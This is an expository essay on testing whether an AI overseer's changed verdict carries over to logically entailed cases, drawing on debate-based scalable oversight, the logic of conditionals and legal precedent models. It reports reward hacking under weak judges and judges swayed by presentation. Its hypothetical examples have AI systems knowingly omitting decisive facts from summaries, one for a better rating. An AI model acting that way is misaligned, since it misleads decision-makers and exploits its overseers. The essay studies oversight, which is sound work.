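# Testing whether an overseer's changed verdict carries over to the cases it entails

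## What a changed verdict leaves open, and how linked cases test it

An overseer is a person or model whose judgments developers use to evaluate or steer an AI system. The overseer reads an answer or a record of what the system did and gives a verdict, such as "acceptable", "unacceptable", or a probability that some claim is true. Overseers sometimes change a verdict after hearing arguments about the case. One way to examine such a change is to ask the overseer about other cases that nobody discussed, but whose verdicts follow from the new one and other things the overseer accepts. If those verdicts change as well, the change has carried over.

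Suppose a school board must decide whether to buy an old building and turn it into classrooms. An AI system summarises the surveyor's report for the board. The report describes a leaking roof that would take six months to repair. The system has read this but leaves it out, because the repair would delay a project that would benefit the pupils. A human overseer first judges the summary acceptable, but changes her verdict to unacceptable after a discussion. The argument that changed her verdict rested on the principle that a summary for people who must decide is unacceptable if its author knowingly leaves out a fact that would change their decision.

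Her new verdict alone implies nothing about any other summary. She can condemn the school-board summary and approve of a medical summary with a similar gap without contradicting herself, because the verdicts are about different summaries. She contradicts herself only if she also accepts a principle that covers both cases or the claim that they are alike in every respect that matters. An experimenter therefore cannot call an unchanged verdict on a linked case a failure without first establishing that the overseer accepts such a premise.

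### Judges who hear arguments from AI systems

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their overseers at most of the skills a task requires. Developers use the overseer's verdicts in training, rewarding the system for outputs the overseer approves. If the overseer keeps making the same mistake, the system learns to exploit it.

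Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this on mathematics problems. When a weaker model judged the solutions without a critic, the reward of the model being trained kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided, accuracy held up. The researchers could measure accuracy because mathematics problems have an answer key, which they kept out of the training. One of their examples of a task without such a key is summarising long documents, as in the school-board case. Nobody can look up whether the overseer's new verdict on that summary is right, but one can observe how she uses it.

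Debate is the best-known proposal for helping a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested that two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a lie is hard to keep up against an equally able opponent with a strong incentive to expose it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge first wrote down a probability for each of two answers, and then both debaters submitted opening statements simultaneously. After that, the judge and debaters took turns, and at each of her turns the judge gave new probabilities and chose whether to continue or stop. They also introduced consultancy, in which a single expert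 argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. The verdict from either debate or consultancy can also be used directly in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats both as ways for a weak judge to label a stronger model's answers for reward.

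### Why the change alone is not enough

Experimenters can record a judge's verdict before and after the arguments, but a difference between the two does not necessarily mean the judge has learned something. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, with the help of one AI consultant or two AI debaters. The mainstream judges changed their answer in 38.3% of consultancy sessions. In 22.9% of sessions they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so about three in five changes were for the worse. With debate, they changed their answer in 24.1% of sessions and switched from right to wrong in 8.6%, so more than one in three changes were for the worse.

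In the consultancies, when the consultant backed a mainstream judge's first answer, the judge abandoned it only about 9% of the time. When the consultant argued against it, the judge switched in 77.5% of sessions if the consultant was right and in 60.5% if the consultant was wrong. Whether the consultant was right made some difference, but much less than whether the consultant supported the judge's first answer.

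Presentation also affects verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rewrote one side's speeches in debates about detective stories, using devices such as jargon and padding. Verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Confidence isn't much of a guide to correctness either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

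One might wait and see whether the change lasts. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, did so. Their 53 participants rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager's promoting a relative who works badly. A chatbot then discussed four of the scenarios with each participant, pushing high ratings down and low ratings up, while another chatbot made neutral conversation about four others. Among the 26 participants whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, the low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale and stood at 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of the control scenarios did not change significantly. (Pushing every rating towards the middle invites the suspicion that the ratings would have drifted there anyway, but Teng and colleagues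 report that further analyses excluded this.)

The changes lasted, but the participants rated the same scenarios every time, so we don't know whether those who changed their minds about that manager would also judge a head teacher who hires a cousin differently. They also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and those ratings shifted only inconsistently in the chatbot's direction. Whether this is incoherent depends on whether the participants believe that worse acts always deserve heavier punishment. Someone who doesn't believe this can change one rating but not the other without being incoherent.

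A change in verdict is exposure-specific if it is confined to the case, wording or arguments the overseer met. The school-board overseer may have understood the principle and be ready to apply it elsewhere. Or she may have been struck by a vivid phrase about wet classrooms, or may only remember that the discussion ended on "unacceptable". If asked again about the school-board summary, she will probably give the same answer whichever of these is true, so the difference can only show on something new. For this reason, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked some judges about a related subtopic instead of the one they had heard debated.

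### What connects one case to another

The discussed case is the one that people argued over in front of the overseer, here the school-board summary. A probe item is an undiscussed case that the experimenter gives her to see whether the changed verdict carries over. The link is the argument, with every premise stated, by which the verdict on the probe item follows from what she now accepts.

Here, a conclusion "follows" from an argument's premises, the statements it starts from, only if they entail it, meaning that it cannot be false if they are all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* notes that an entailed conclusion may still be false, because the premises may not all be true.

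Suppose the probe item is a medical summary. An AI system summarises a patient's file for the patient, who must choose whether to have an operation. The system knows of a possible complication that would lead the patient to refuse, and leaves it out so as not to delay an operation that would probably help. The link runs like this:

1. A summary for people who must decide is unacceptable if its author knowingly leaves out a fact that would change their decision.
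2. The summary is for the patient, who must decide.
3. Its author knew of the complication and left it out.
4. Knowing of the complication would have changed the patient's decision.

Together these premises entail that the medical summary is unacceptable, which is the entailed verdict. The school-board verdict is not one of the premises. It matters as evidence because, if the overseer accepted premise 1, she did so in the discussion that changed that verdict. But she may have changed her mind for a narrower reason, such as learning that damp from that roof would soon make the classrooms unsafe for children. In that case she has learned something real, but it doesn't commit her to a new verdict about the patient.

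Premise 1 is a principle, a general statement about what makes cases of some kind acceptable or not. Some principles are hedged, such as "other things equal, lying is wrong", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). With a hedged principle, the link needs one more premise, that nothing else about the new case makes a difference. Holists about reasons also hold that a consideration can count against an act in one case and count for nothing, or even in favour, in another. For example, that a remark would be funny is sometimes a reason to make it and sometimes a reason to keep quiet. An overseer who thinks this way might condemn the roof omission because it would have changed the vote, but deny that the same consideration settles the medical case. Her position is coherent because she rejects premise 1 as it stands.

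Now suppose she accepts all four premises and still calls the medical summary acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes a norm, due to the philosopher Hartry Field, that applies to her: anyone who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe its premises while failing to believe its conclusion. This forbids a combination of attitudes and leaves it to her how to get out of it. She can change her verdict on the medical summary to the entailed one, which is propagation. But Harman (1984) observes that one should sometimes abandon a premise rather than accept what follows from it. She might look hard at the medical case, remain sure that the summary is fine, and give up the principle, perhaps along with her new verdict on the school board. That is retraction, and it restores coherence just as well. (Coherence is in any case no guarantee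 of correctness, since an overseer can apply a bad principle faultlessly.)

Harman also warns against cluttering the mind with trivial beliefs, so the overseer need not have worked out her views on patients' summaries in advance. The test depends on the answer she gives when shown the case.

### Other items for the school-board case

The medical summary shares only a principle with the discussed case. An experimenter can also use that principle in reverse, because anyone who accepts "if A then B" is committed to its contrapositive, "if not B then not A". The experimenter tells the overseer that a parks committee has received an acceptable summary of a playground inspection. The experimenter then asks whether the summary's author could have knowingly left out a fact that would have changed the committee's decision. The principle entails that the answer is no. An overseer who has only learned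 to answer "unacceptable" whenever an omission comes up can't answer this question from that habit.

Another item keeps the school setting but changes the stakes. A second building has a cracked beam that could bring down a ceiling, and the repair would take two weeks. The system again leaves the defect out of its summary to avoid delay. The defect is worse than the leaking roof in the first case, and the delay is shorter than the six months there. Both differences make the omission harder to excuse, so an overseer who condemns the first omission and accepts that the cases are otherwise alike is committed to condemning the second. Here the school-board verdict does serve as a premise, and the inference doesn't need the general principle.

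A near-miss item looks like the discussed case but lacks the feature on which the link depends. Suppose the page about the leaking roof was missing from the system's copy of the report, so the system left out the defect without knowing about it. The board is as badly informed as in the discussed case, but the principle is about what an author *knowingly* leaves out, so it gives the overseer no reason to change her verdict on this summary. It does not require her to approve either, because it names only one way for a summary to be unacceptable, and she may have thought all along that a system should notice a missing page. The experimenter therefore needs her verdict on the near miss from before the discussion to compare with the one after. If she approved of it before and condemns it after, the principle does not justify the change.

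Finally, an unrelated item has no link to the discussed case. For example, an AI tutor writes a pupil's homework essay because the pupil asked for it. A principle about summaries and omissions doesn't apply here. If the overseer's verdict on the tutor changes from acceptable to unacceptable along with the others, the discussion may have made her stricter about AI systems in general, and her new verdict on the medical summary may come more from that strictness than from the principle.

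## Links through a shared principle and its contrapositive

The school-board overseer's new verdict bears on the medical summary only by way of a principle that covers both. Say that a summary has feature F if its readers must decide something and its author knowingly left out a fact that would have changed their decision. The link then has four lines:

1. Every summary with feature F is unacceptable.
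2. Therefore, if the medical summary has feature F, it is unacceptable.
3. The medical summary has feature F.
4. Therefore, the medical summary is unacceptable.

Line 1 is the principle the overseer accepts, and line 2 applies it to one summary. Line 3 is a factual premise with three parts: the patient must decide, the system knew of the complication, and the complication would have led the patient to refuse. Line 4, the entailed verdict, follows from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p".

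### Disputed facts and other reasons

An overseer can accept the principle and reject line 3. She may doubt that the patient would have refused, since most people who need an operation go ahead with it. Or she may think that a system can process a sentence about a complication without *knowing* anything about it. Either way, she can coherently call the medical summary acceptable, and the experimenter learns something about her view of the facts but not whether her new verdict carries over.

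Careful writing prevents much of this. Suppose the patient has told the clinic that he would refuse any operation that might damage his voice, and the system's working notes mention both this request and the risk to his voice. That leaves little to dispute. The experimenter should still ask the overseer whether she agrees with the three claims, but only after her verdict, because the questions would draw her attention to feature F. (Asking late has a cost too. Someone who has just approved of the summary has a motive to deny any fact that makes her look inconsistent.)

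An error in line 1 is harder to notice. Line 1 is wrong, for example, for an overseer who was moved only by the danger of damp classrooms. Her verdict on the school board changed just as it would have if line 1 were right, so the experimenter has to ask for her reason without revealing what the probe items will be about.

The safest way to elicit the overseer's principle is to ask, straight after the new verdict, what changed their mind. The experimenter can then ask what another summary would have to share with this one to be unacceptable for the same reason, and whether a summary could share that and still be acceptable. None of these questions mentions patients, playgrounds or missing pages. Offering a list of principles is riskier, because an overseer who sees feature F stated may adopt it immediately. If the experimenter needs a list to make answers comparable, it should also include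 a principle about children's safety and a few others of similar length.

Even an open-ended question about an overseer's reason may affect her later answers, since putting a rule into words may lead her to follow it more faithfully. An experimenter can check this by asking half the overseers for their reason before the probe items and the other half afterwards.

Telling the overseer to assume the principle, though simpler, would defeat the purpose of the test, because she could then condemn the medical summary by reasoning from a principle she doesn't believe. Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, point out that people may resist even modus ponens when they disbelieve the "if" sentence. Many people who are told that the environment will be safer if the UK builds more nuclear power plants, and that the UK will build them, deny it follows that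 the environment will be safer. Strict instructions to assume the premises make people more likely to draw that conclusion.

### Using the principle in reverse

If an acceptable summary had feature F, then by the principle it would also be unacceptable. No summary is both, so it can't have feature F. The same reasoning applies to every acceptable summary, which establishes the contrapositive, that if a summary is acceptable, it lacks feature F.

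The playground item applies this in a question about what the author of an acceptable summary could have left out. The item must state that the parks committee has a decision to make, because otherwise the summary could lack feature F merely because nobody had anything to decide. "Acceptable" must also be the overseer's own verdict ("suppose you found this summary acceptable"). If the item reports only that the committee was satisfied, she can reply that the committee was wrong.

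Strictly speaking, the overseer answers this item by modus tollens rather than contraposition. Contraposition turns one conditional into another and involves no particular summary. Modus tollens takes a conditional whose second half is false of a particular case and concludes that its first half is false of that case too. To test contraposition itself, the experimenter would ask whether *any* summary could be acceptable if its author had knowingly left out such a fact.

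Both inferences are easy to confuse with two fallacies. Evans and colleagues list modus ponens and modus tollens as valid, and denying the antecedent and affirming the consequent as invalid. Applied to the overseer's principle, they look like this:

| Inference | What the overseer learns | What she concludes | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The summary has feature F | It is unacceptable | Yes |
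| Modus tollens | The summary is acceptable | It lacks feature F | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The summary lacks feature F | It is acceptable | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The summary is unacceptable | It has feature F | No |

One counterexample shows that both inferences are fallacies. A summary that mentions the leaking roof but mistakenly gives the repair cost as a tenth of the true figure is unacceptable, even though it doesn't knowingly leave anything out.

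The experimenter can also use the fallacies as test items, for example by telling the overseer that a summary is unacceptable and asking whether its author must have left something out. An overseer who reasons from the principle will answer that this doesn't follow. If she merely associates omissions with bad summaries, she will probably get this item wrong, though she may get the playground item right because she doesn't expect a good summary to have omissions.

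### Rules that hold only usually

The contrapositive depends on the word "every" in line 1. Plenty of people would accept only that summaries with feature F are *usually* unacceptable, and the contrapositive of that weaker rule may fail completely.

Suppose an overseer is looking through 100 summaries by a poor system. Let A be "the summary has feature F" and B be "the summary is unacceptable". She thinks that P(A) = 0.9, that P(B given A) = 0.9, and that P(B given not-A) = 0.9 as well, because the summaries without feature F are mostly bad for other reasons. Her 100 summaries then divide up as follows:

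| | Unacceptable (B) | Acceptable (not-B) |
|---|---|---|
| Has feature F (A) | 81 | 9 |
| Lacks feature F (not-A) | 9 | 1 |

*The Logic of Conditionals* (Adams, 1965) uses betting to explain how firmly to accept "if A then B". A bet on the conditional is off if A turns out false, so only the cases where A is true matter. The probability of the conditional is therefore P(B given A). Of the 90 summaries with feature F, 81 are unacceptable, so her probability for "if a summary has F, it is unacceptable" should be 0.9.

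The contrapositive is "if not-B then not-A", so now only the acceptable summaries matter:

P(not-A given not-B) = P(not-A and not-B) / P(not-B) = 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1

Nine of the ten acceptable summaries have feature F. If the experimenter picks one of these ten and asks whether its author knowingly left out a decisive fact, the overseer should answer "probably", even though she accepts the rule with a probability of 0.9.

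In *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* (2015), Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues call an inference from a single premise probabilistically valid if the conclusion can never coherently be less probable than the premise. Contraposition is not valid in this sense, and making the rule stronger doesn't change that. If every 0.9 in the example becomes 0.99, the probability of the conditional rises to 0.99 and that of the contrapositive falls to 0.01.

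Adams also worked out that the conditional can be highly probable and its contrapositive improbable only if B is highly probable in any case. In such cases people tend to say "even if". Someone who says that the game will be played even if it rains would not infer that, if there is no game, it didn't rain. The overseer's 100 summaries are such a case, since most are unacceptable even if nothing is missing. If a better system produces feature F in only one summary in ten, and only one in ten of its other summaries is unacceptable, the same rule, with a probability of 0.9, has a contrapositive with a probability of about 0.99. So an experimenter can't tell how far a "usually" rule supports its contrapositive without knowing how the overseer judges summaries in general.

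None of this applies to an exceptionless principle, because the nine acceptable summaries with feature F would not exist and every remaining acceptable summary would lack F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* traces similar failures to the difference between "all" and "almost all". Some inferences preserve certainty, but if a premise is even slightly uncertain, the probability of the conclusion can drop to zero. The same encyclopedia's *The Logic of Conditionals* shows this divide among formal systems. Contraposition holds for the strict conditional, on which "if A then B" means that A without B is impossible, but it holds in none of the nine systems the entry highlights for looser conditionals.

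Modus tollens seems to do better, because Adams's later theory counts it as valid, meaning that the conclusion's uncertainty never exceeds the sum of the premises' uncertainties. But this helps the overseer only if both premises are probable at the same time, and before the experimenter tells her anything, she gives "this summary is acceptable" a probability of just 0.1. Van Rooij and Mirabile (2022), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Entailment*, argue that modus tollens fails just as contraposition does if the second premise is newly learned. In their example, a mother believes that her daughter Lucy will get a job at a bank if she does well in the interview, then hears that Lucy won't get it. She needn't conclude that the interview went badly, because the competition may have been fierce. Most participants in their experiment rejected inferences of this kind.

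A reviewer of their article suggested instead that modus tollens is valid but the mother stops believing the conditional when she hears the news. Van Rooij and Mirabile reply that one could explain away the failure of contraposition the same way. The outcome for the playground item is the same under either explanation. An overseer with a "usually" rule who learns that the summary is acceptable may coherently decide either that nothing was left out or that this is one of the exceptions.

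### Exceptions, duties and a dissenting view

Not every rule with exceptions is about frequencies. An overseer may mean that feature F makes a summary unacceptable *unless something special applies*, without any idea how often that happens. Reasoning from such a rule is defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so that further information can defeat it. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, study rules of the form "if a, normally b" and reject contraposition for them. Their proof is short, and it works on the overseer's rule:

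1. If a summary has feature F, it is normally unacceptable.
2. If a summary is acceptable, it normally lacks feature F. (Contraposition of line 1.)
3. If a summary is acceptable, it is normally not one that has feature F *and* whose reader asked to be spared the details. (A summary that lacks feature F can't have feature F and something else besides.)
4. If a summary has feature F and its reader asked to be spared the details, it is normally unacceptable. (Contraposition of line 3.)

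The overseer may have put "normally" in line 1 to allow an exception for readers who would rather not know, and line 4 removes that exception. The same steps would remove any other exception she might have in mind.

Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, would instead keep contraposition and reject the step to line 3. On their view, a defeasible argument is good because its premise is in some sense incompatible with the falsity of its conclusion, and incompatibility is symmetric. If "Sophie is French" is a reason to think she can read French, then "Sophie cannot read French" is a reason to think she isn't French.

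Probabilities support part of this. In the batch of 100 summaries, feature F is no reason to think a summary unacceptable, since the proportion of unacceptable summaries is 0.9 with or without it, so Crupi and colleagues could say that there is no argument to contrapose. If P(B given not-A) is lowered to 0.8, feature F gives some reason to think so, and learning that a summary is acceptable raises the probability that it lacks feature F from 0.1 to 0.18. The change is in the direction they would expect, but "probably not" is still the wrong answer to the playground item. The Sophie example also concerns evidence. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Contraposition of Defeasible Rules*, argues that whether such rules contrapose depends on whether the reasoning is epistemic or constitutive, roughly, whether it concerns what is the case or what counts as what. The overseer's principle looks constitutive,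 because the omission makes the summary unacceptable and isn't merely a sign that it is, so the Sophie example is a doubtful guide to it.

Principles containing "ought" are also easy to contrapose incorrectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses someone who ought to apologise if she doesn't keep a promise. If she never apologises, it doesn't follow that she kept the promise, because she may have broken it and then failed to apologise. Read without exceptions, the conditional's contrapositive is that if she has no *duty* to apologise, she kept the promise. An overseer might likewise express her principle as "if an author knows a fact that would change the decision, the author ought to include it". An item that describes a summary without the fact and asks whether the author knew it then has no entailed answer, because the author may have known the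 fact and failed to include it.

In some logics, contraposition fails even for the duty itself. Prakken and Sergot's *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* examines a family of logics that interpret obligations by ranking possible worlds by preference. Roughly, "if A, it ought to be that B" is true if B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds. For example, if the school board is short of time, the summary ought to mention the roof. It doesn't follow that, if the summary doesn't mention the roof, the board ought not to be short of time. This is another case of Adams's "even if", since the summary ought to mention the roof whether or not the board is short of time.

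An experimenter doesn't need to settle these disputes, because the overseer has already said whether a summary could have the feature she objects to and still be acceptable. The contrapositive item has an entailed answer if she said no, and none if she said yes.

### Giving up the principle

Suppose the overseer allows no exceptions, agrees that the medical summary has feature F, and still finds it acceptable. She can accept or reject each of three things: the principle, the factual premise and the entailed verdict. That makes eight combinations, and the link forbids only hers, in which she accepts the first two and rejects the last. (Field's norm also forbids her to accept both premises and remain undecided about the summary.)

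If she retracts her verdict, she in effect contraposes the whole argument. She reasons that this summary has feature F and is acceptable, so not every summary with feature F is unacceptable.

If she retracts the principle, she may or may not have to give up her new verdict on the school-board summary. She might adopt a narrower principle, that feature F makes a summary unacceptable unless the author left out the fact for the reader's own good. The medical summary is then exempt, because the system left out the fact so that the patient would have an operation that would probably help him. Her new verdict on the school-board summary stands, because that system left out the fact for the sake of the pupils, not the board members who read the summary. But if she exempts every omission that serves a good end, the school-board summary is exempt as well, and she has to find another reason for condemning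 it or go back to her old verdict.

An overseer can always narrow a principle this way without contradiction, for example to "every summary with feature F except medical ones". To test whether an exemption is more than an excuse, the experimenter can apply it to a new case. Suppose a system leaves a risk out of a summary for a client choosing a pension, so that the risk won't put him off starting to save. An overseer who exempts omissions made for the reader's own good can't condemn this summary merely because it has feature F.

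People are likely to abandon some principles as soon as they meet a real case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frank Jackson's early account of conditionals, on which a speaker who asserts "if A then B" indicates that she would still believe it if she learned A. Someone who believes it only because she thinks A is false will abandon it on learning A rather than conclude B. An overseer may have agreed to the principle only because she couldn't imagine a well-meaning author knowingly leaving out a decisive fact, and the medical summary gives her an example of such an author.

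If the principle is defeasible, the overseer may not need to retract anything. Kraus and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that most birds fly and that penguins don't. When they learn that the bird Tweety is a penguin, they drop the conclusion that Tweety flies but keep both beliefs. Similarly, if the overseer holds that feature F *normally* makes a summary unacceptable, she can approve of the medical summary and keep her principle, provided she thinks something special applies to that summary. The link rules out her verdict only if she also accepts that nothing special applies.

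In the playground item, the overseer is inconsistent if she accepts the exceptionless principle, grants that the summary is acceptable, and answers that its author may have knowingly left out a decisive fact. Answering "I can't tell" is also inconsistent, because the principle settles the question. She can consistently answer no or give up the principle. She can also reply that she would no longer call the summary acceptable if she found such an omission, which applies the principle correctly.

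An overseer can change her mind without saying so while she reads a probe item, so what she said earlier about her principle may be out of date by the time she gives her verdict. After the last item, the experimenter should ask again whether she accepts the principle, whether she allows exceptions, and what she now thinks of the school-board summary. If she still holds the principle without exceptions, agrees about the facts and approves of the medical summary, her answers are incoherent. If she has dropped the principle, they may be coherent even though the changed verdict did not carry over.

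## Links through analogous facts

An overseer may be unable to state a principle, or may give hers up when she meets a hard case. Her new verdict can still commit her to verdicts on other cases, as in the item about the cracked beam, where the omission was harder to excuse than the one she had condemned. Lawyers argue from precedents in this way, and researchers in AI and law have worked out exactly when an earlier decision settles a later case.

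Much of this work goes back to HYPO, a program that Rissland and Ashley built in the 1980s to generate both sides' arguments in trade secret disputes. HYPO and its successor CATO describe a case by features that favour one side or the other (Prakken, 2021, *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*). For example, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, and it favours the defendant if anyone could have reverse-engineered the product. The programs cited past cases and pointed out differences, but they didn't compute a winner. Horty (2011) later defined when past decisions leave only one outcome open.

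### Factors for and against

A factor is a feature that is either present or absent and that favours one verdict. Suppose the discussion of the school-board summary also brought out that damp from the roof would make the classrooms unhealthy. The overseer might then list three factors for "unacceptable" and two for "acceptable":

- u1: the missing fact would have changed a decision that the readers had to make
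- u2: the author knew the fact and left it out
- u3: the fact concerned a danger to somebody's health
- a1: the author meant to benefit somebody
- a2: mentioning the fact would have delayed something worthwhile

Which cases a factor covers depends on its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates this with a manufacturer who was liable to a person made ill by a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The ginger beer could be described as a beverage, an article for human use, or something that can injure people if its maker is negligent. Similarly, u3 could be about damp, dangers to children, or dangers to health in general, and only the last also fits the patient's operation. The experimenter should therefore take the wording from the overseer's account of what changed her mind.

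Let X be the facts of the discussed case and Y those of a new one. X_U is the set of factors in X that favour "unacceptable", and X_A the set that favour "acceptable". Y is at least as strong as X for "unacceptable" if

X_U ⊆ Y_U and Y_A ⊆ X_A

That is, everything that counted against the old summary also counts against the new one, and everything that counts for the new one already counted for the old one. Under Horty's result model, an overseer who judged X unacceptable must judge Y unacceptable too. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, "with stronger reason". The overseer doesn't have to say how much each factor weighs. Her verdict on X shows that X_U outweighs X_A, and adding factors to X_U or removing them from X_A can't reverse that.

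The school-board verdict settles a case in which a library board must decide whether to buy a disused bank. The bank's ceiling contains asbestos that would take two months to remove, and the board has asked about asbestos. The system knows about it but leaves it out of its summary because it expects a favourable summary to earn a better rating. Factors u1, u2 and u3 are all present, and so is a new factor, u4, that the readers had asked about the fact. On the other side, a2 remains but a1 is gone, since the system wasn't trying to benefit anybody. Every difference from the school-board case makes this omission worse.

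The medical summary is different. It has u1, u2 and u3, and it has a1 and a2, but the system left out the complication for the good of the reader himself. If the overseer counts this as a further factor for "acceptable", a3, then Y_A is no longer part of X_A, and her verdict on the school board leaves the medical case open. An overseer who holds the exceptionless principle from the previous section must condemn the medical summary, while one who has only condemned the school-board summary need not. (Some people think it worse to keep a patient in the dark for his own good. For them a3 belongs on the other side, and the case is closed again.)

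The summary with the missing page lacks u2, because the system never knew about the roof, so the new verdict doesn't constrain this case. It doesn't require approval either, since *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that a missing factor doesn't usually count in the other party's favour. In the examples Mullins (2026) gives in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, a defendant in a trade-secrets case gains nothing from *not* having bribed anyone, but the absence of a leash on a passenger's animal does seem to favour the airline that refused to carry it. The overseer has to decide whether honest ignorance is an excuse or merely the absence of an offence.

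Factors ignore degree, so a delay of ten years would count the same as one of six months. The cracked beam item needs what Prakken calls dimensions, features with a range of values. In the model he proposes, one only has to specify which direction of change favours which outcome. For the beam item, it is enough to specify that a more dangerous defect and a shorter delay each favour "unacceptable".

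### What the stated ground adds

The result model takes no account of why the overseer reached her verdict. Horty's reason model also records the ground she gave, a set R of factors taken from X_U. As Prakken proves, provided the past decisions are consistent with one another, the verdict on Y must be "unacceptable" if for some past case with that verdict

R ⊆ Y_U and Y_A ⊆ X_A

Only the first condition has changed, and it is now easier to meet because R may be much smaller than X_U. The reason model therefore settles every case that the result model settles, and usually more. If the ground includes every factor on the winning side, the two models coincide, so *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model.

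Suppose a charity's trustees must decide whether to rent a hall for evening language classes. The lease forbids evening use, and changing it would take three months. The system knows this but leaves it out of its summary so that the refugees who need the classes can start at once. Nobody's health is in danger, so u3 is missing and the result model allows either verdict. But if the overseer condemned the school-board summary on the ground that its author knowingly left out a decisive fact, then R is {u1, u2}, and she has already ranked u1 and u2 together above a1 and a2 together. To approve of the hall summary, she would have to reverse that ranking, because only a1 and a2 favor it.

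An overseer who changed the verdict only because of the damp has a different ground, {u3}, and different commitments. The table gives the verdict each model requires on the four new summaries, assuming that a3 favours "acceptable" and that ignorance is not an excuse.

| New summary | Factors for "unacceptable" | Factors for "acceptable" | Result model | Reason model, ground {u1, u2} | Reason model, ground {u3} |
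|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | u1, u2, u3, u4 | a2 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Hall | u1, u2 | a1, a2 | Open | Unacceptable | Open |
| Medical | u1, u2, u3 | a1, a2, a3 | Open | Open | Open |
| Missing page | u1, u3 | a2 | Open | Open | Unacceptable |

The two overseers changed the same verdict on the same facts, but one objects to knowing omissions and the other to hidden dangers. The hall case tests only the first overseer, and the missing-page summary tests only the second. The summary is an ordinary probe item for the second overseer, whose objection entails a verdict on it, and a near-miss item for the first.

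The reason model also restricts which reasons the overseer can give for her verdict in an open case. In an example from Mullins, a court lets an airline refuse a passenger's pet crocodile as a safety risk, even though the animal is caged or leashed. Another passenger then brings a leashed assistance dog that is also a safety risk. The court cannot find for her because the dog is leashed, since safety outweighed that reason in the first case, but it can find for her because the dog is an assistance animal. Similarly, the overseer can approve of the medical summary because the omission was for the reader's own good, but not merely because the system meant well. An experimenter who records only the overseer's verdict cannot tell whether her reason was permitted.

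### Narrowing the ground, and older verdicts

Faced with the hall, the overseer may say that she objected to the school-board summary because of the danger to health as well as the concealment. That changes R from {u1, u2} to {u1, u2, u3} and frees her to approve. When courts do this, Mullins calls it restrictive reinterpretation and regards it as a limited form of overruling. A court that distinguishes a new case adds to what is known about how it ranks reasons, whereas a court that narrows an old ground withdraws part of that ranking. Mullins proves that if courts could narrow every ground as far as the facts allowed, the reason model would constrain them no more than the result model does.

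For this reason the experimenter should write down the overseer's ground before showing her any probe item, and record any later narrowing as a partial retraction. The proof also shows why a fortiori items are so useful. As long as the overseer stands by her verdict, she has to condemn the library summary, however far she narrows her ground within the facts of the school-board case.

She can still retract that verdict, as she could when the link was a principle. A court without the power to overrule a precedent has to treat it as correctly decided, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on precedent says that individuals don't normally regard their past decisions as binding.

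Her older verdicts can also conflict with the new one. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two precedents that conflict because the case with more in the plaintiff's favour went to the defendant, so that a third case should go both ways. An overseer who has just changed her mind is quite likely to have made conflicting decisions like these. Last month she may have approved of a summary with u1, u2 and u3 against it and only a1 in its favour, which is worse than the one she now condemns. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, extends the reason model to sets of conflicting decisions, but an experimenter can ask the overseer whether she still agrees with the old verdict. If she withdraws it, only the new one constrains her.

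### Can likeness entail anything?

Everything so far assumes that a factor favours the same side wherever it appears. The philosopher W. D. Ross assumed this about duties such as keeping promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought there could be exceptionless principles about what counts for or against an act, but not about what to do overall. The factor models need only the first kind of principle, but moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy deny that even those exist.

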